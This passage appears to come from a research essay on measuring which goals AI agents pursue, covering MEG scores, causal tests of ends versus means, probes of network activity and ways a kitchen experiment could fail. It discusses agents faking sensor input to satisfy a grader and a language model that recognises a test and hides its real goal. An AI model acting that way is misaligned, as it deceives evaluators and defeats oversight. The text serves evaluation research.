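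In the intact apricot kitchen, MEG would identify the wrong goal for an agent that wanted only the grader's signal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if one variable blocks every path from an agent's decision to a second variable, the agent's MEG score for the first is at least as high as its score for the second. While the tools are locked away, the apricot blocks every path from the agent's action to the camera's picture, the signal and the display, so this agent would score at least as high for apricots as for the signal. On an unbroken chain, MEG therefore tends to find distal goals whether or not the agent has them, while correlation tends to find proximal ones. Unlocking the tools solves this, because the card lets the agent change the picture without affecting the apricot.

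A second problem is that MEG is as high for an agent that reliably avoids something as for one that reliably pursues it. If every test is a choice between the object and the image, an agent that chooses the image 80 percent of the time scores 0.19 for both goals. MacDermott and colleagues mention a possible fix, making the score negative when the agent does worse than chance. The image would then score 0.19 and the object −0.19.

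MEG also gives low scores for easy goals. In a grid with a cliff, enlarging the target area from one square to four lowered the score of an agent that always reached it, because more policies now did well by accident. If holding up a card is easier than fetching fruit, MEG will tend to understate how strongly an agent pursues the image. The score also depends on the choice of variables. With a flexible enough set of utility functions, any deterministic agent gets a perfect score for pursuing its own movements.

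### Ends and means

An agent might light the lamp as an end in itself or because a lit lamp leads to more fruit. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a procedure for telling these two motives apart. It defines an agent as something that would change its policy if its actions came to have different effects.

In the paper's example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares, with cheese usually in the right-hand one. It slips in the wrong direction a quarter of the time. If it learns that it now slips three quarters of the time, it will aim left to end up on the right, so its position seems to matter to it. If the link between position and cheese is cut, so that where the mouse ends up no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it stops adapting to the ice. This shows that its position was only a means. The mouse does adapt to where the cheese is, even if getting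 it has no further effects, so the cheese is an end.

The same procedure would work for the lamp. The experimenter removes all the consequences of lighting it, then changes which switch lights it. An agent that learns of the change and uses the new switch wants the lamp lit for its own sake.

However, this procedure requires the agent to adapt. Kenton and colleagues point out that a trained policy with frozen weights generally won't, so it isn't an agent by their definition, although the policy and its training process together are. Retraining the network after each change would make it adapt, but the reward would determine what it adapted to, so the procedure would again measure selection pressure. The procedure is better suited to systems that can find out about a change without new rewards. A language model can read about a change, and Højmark and colleagues' invented documents about graders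 come close to this.

The procedure also separates the parts of a system. In Kenton and colleagues' analysis of a simple actor-critic system, the critic's goal is to predict reward accurately and the actor's is to get a high rating from the critic. The actor and critic of the CoinRun agent had learned different things, so an experimenter who tests only the actor could miss a bias in the critic.

### Looking inside the network

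Arghal and colleagues think behavioural tests need support from evidence about a network's internals. An agent may fail because it lacks ability, and it may behave well because that serves some other goal. They trained probes on the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, the language model in the grids. The probes recovered a rough map of the model's own position and the goal square, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. Researchers can therefore judge an action against what the model represents as true. In the kitchen, this method could distinguish an agent that mistakes wax for fruit from one that can tell them apart and accepts either.

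A probe can find information about the apricot even in an agent that wants the lamp lit, because that agent needs the information too. To learn what the information is used for, an experimenter has to change it. The experimenter could train two probes on episodes in which object and image disagree, one to read whether a planned action will put an apricot on the plate and the other to read whether the camera will show one. The experimenter would then alter the network's activity so that the first reading changes and the second stays the same, see whether the agent picks a different action, and repeat the test with the readings reversed. An agent that pursues the object should respond mostly to changes in the first reading.

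These edits may be hard to make cleanly. Arghal and colleagues' model encoded its map non-linearly, so pushing the activity in a single direction might disturb other beliefs besides the intended one. A good control is to make equally large edits to an irrelevant belief, such as one about the colour of the kitchen wall. For now, internal evidence looks more useful for checking the behavioural test than for replacing it.

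### Is there an objective answer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a measurement only shows how well a system fits the model the researcher chose.

One of their arguments is about how finely to describe a goal. The same behaviour fits a mouse that wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese right now, or just an end to its hunger, and there are always more goals that fit. Another argument uses a mouse that will end up in a black hole whichever way it goes, so we can't tell from its movements whether it wants to be there.

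They also argue against looking for goals inside networks, since different networks can implement the same goal in completely different ways. To demonstrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks. A second classifier did no better than chance at predicting from a network's weights which task it had learned.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit because it specifies which candidate goals are being compared, which answers part of the objection. The kitchen experiment doesn't need a complete description of what the agent wants. The agent can prefer an apricot to a picture of one whether it wants apricots in general or only apricots before noon. In the black hole case, a particular test can't distinguish two goals, but a different test might.

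The result with 1,000 networks is weaker than it looks, because those networks sorted points into two groups and had no goals in the relevant sense. The second classifier was also given only raw weights, whereas Arghal and colleagues probed a network's activity while it worked on a task. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that their result may be due to the kind of classifier they used.

Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the answer depends on the list of candidate goals. If an agent pursued the warmth of the lamp, a test limited to object, image, signal and display would classify its goal as the signal. Researchers can guard against this by checking whether the goal they infer from some tests predicts the agent's choices in tests of a different kind. If they infer that an agent pursues the image, for example, that description should predict what it does when a mirror replaces the card. Rajcic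 and Søgaard accept goals as a useful heuristic, so long as researchers state their assumptions. A heuristic is enough if the aim is to predict what a network will do when it has a longer arm and some wax.

### How the experiment could go wrong

Even a careful version could give the wrong answer in at least four ways.

If the agent has no opportunity to fake its input, it will look as if it has a distal goal whatever it pursues. This can happen unnoticed, for example if the card is out of reach in most kitchens or one sensor has no matching fake. The experimenter can check for this by commanding the agent to fake each input in the same kitchens used for the test.

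**The agent may have no stable goal.** It might always choose the option on the left, or behave differently in each kitchen. Averaged over many agents, such habits could still produce a figure like 64 percent. Preference scores offer a way to check. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* treats preferences as consistent if their log-odds add up. For example, if an agent chooses the image over the object 73 percent of the time (log-odds of 1) and the object over the signal 62 percent of the time (log-odds of 0.5), it should choose the image over the signal about 82 percent of the time (log-odds of 1.5). If its actual rate is far from 82 percent, it doesn't have a single ranking that covers all three.

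**The agent recognises the test.** A small network trained only in the kitchen almost certainly can't do this, but a language model might. If the model has a feedback-side goal and suspects that the testers approve of real apricots, it will choose real apricots, and the testers will misclassify its goal as distal. Telling the model that nobody will grade the episode helps only if the model believes it. It may work better to hide the broken links in ordinary work, where a file and the report about it happen to disagree, and to compare the model's choices there with its choices in obvious tests.

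The reward itself can favour one goal, because many environments give a small penalty for time. In the coloured-object mazes, every step that didn't reach the goal reduced the reward by 0.1. If an agent that watches the lamp can stop one step sooner than an agent that checks the plate, it earns 0.1 more in every episode, and training will select for watching the lamp. To look for such gaps, the experimenter can write four simple programs, each pursuing one of the four goals, and compare their rewards in the second stage before training any networks. The programs should include clumsy versions that drop the fruit or misread the counter, as a beginner would.
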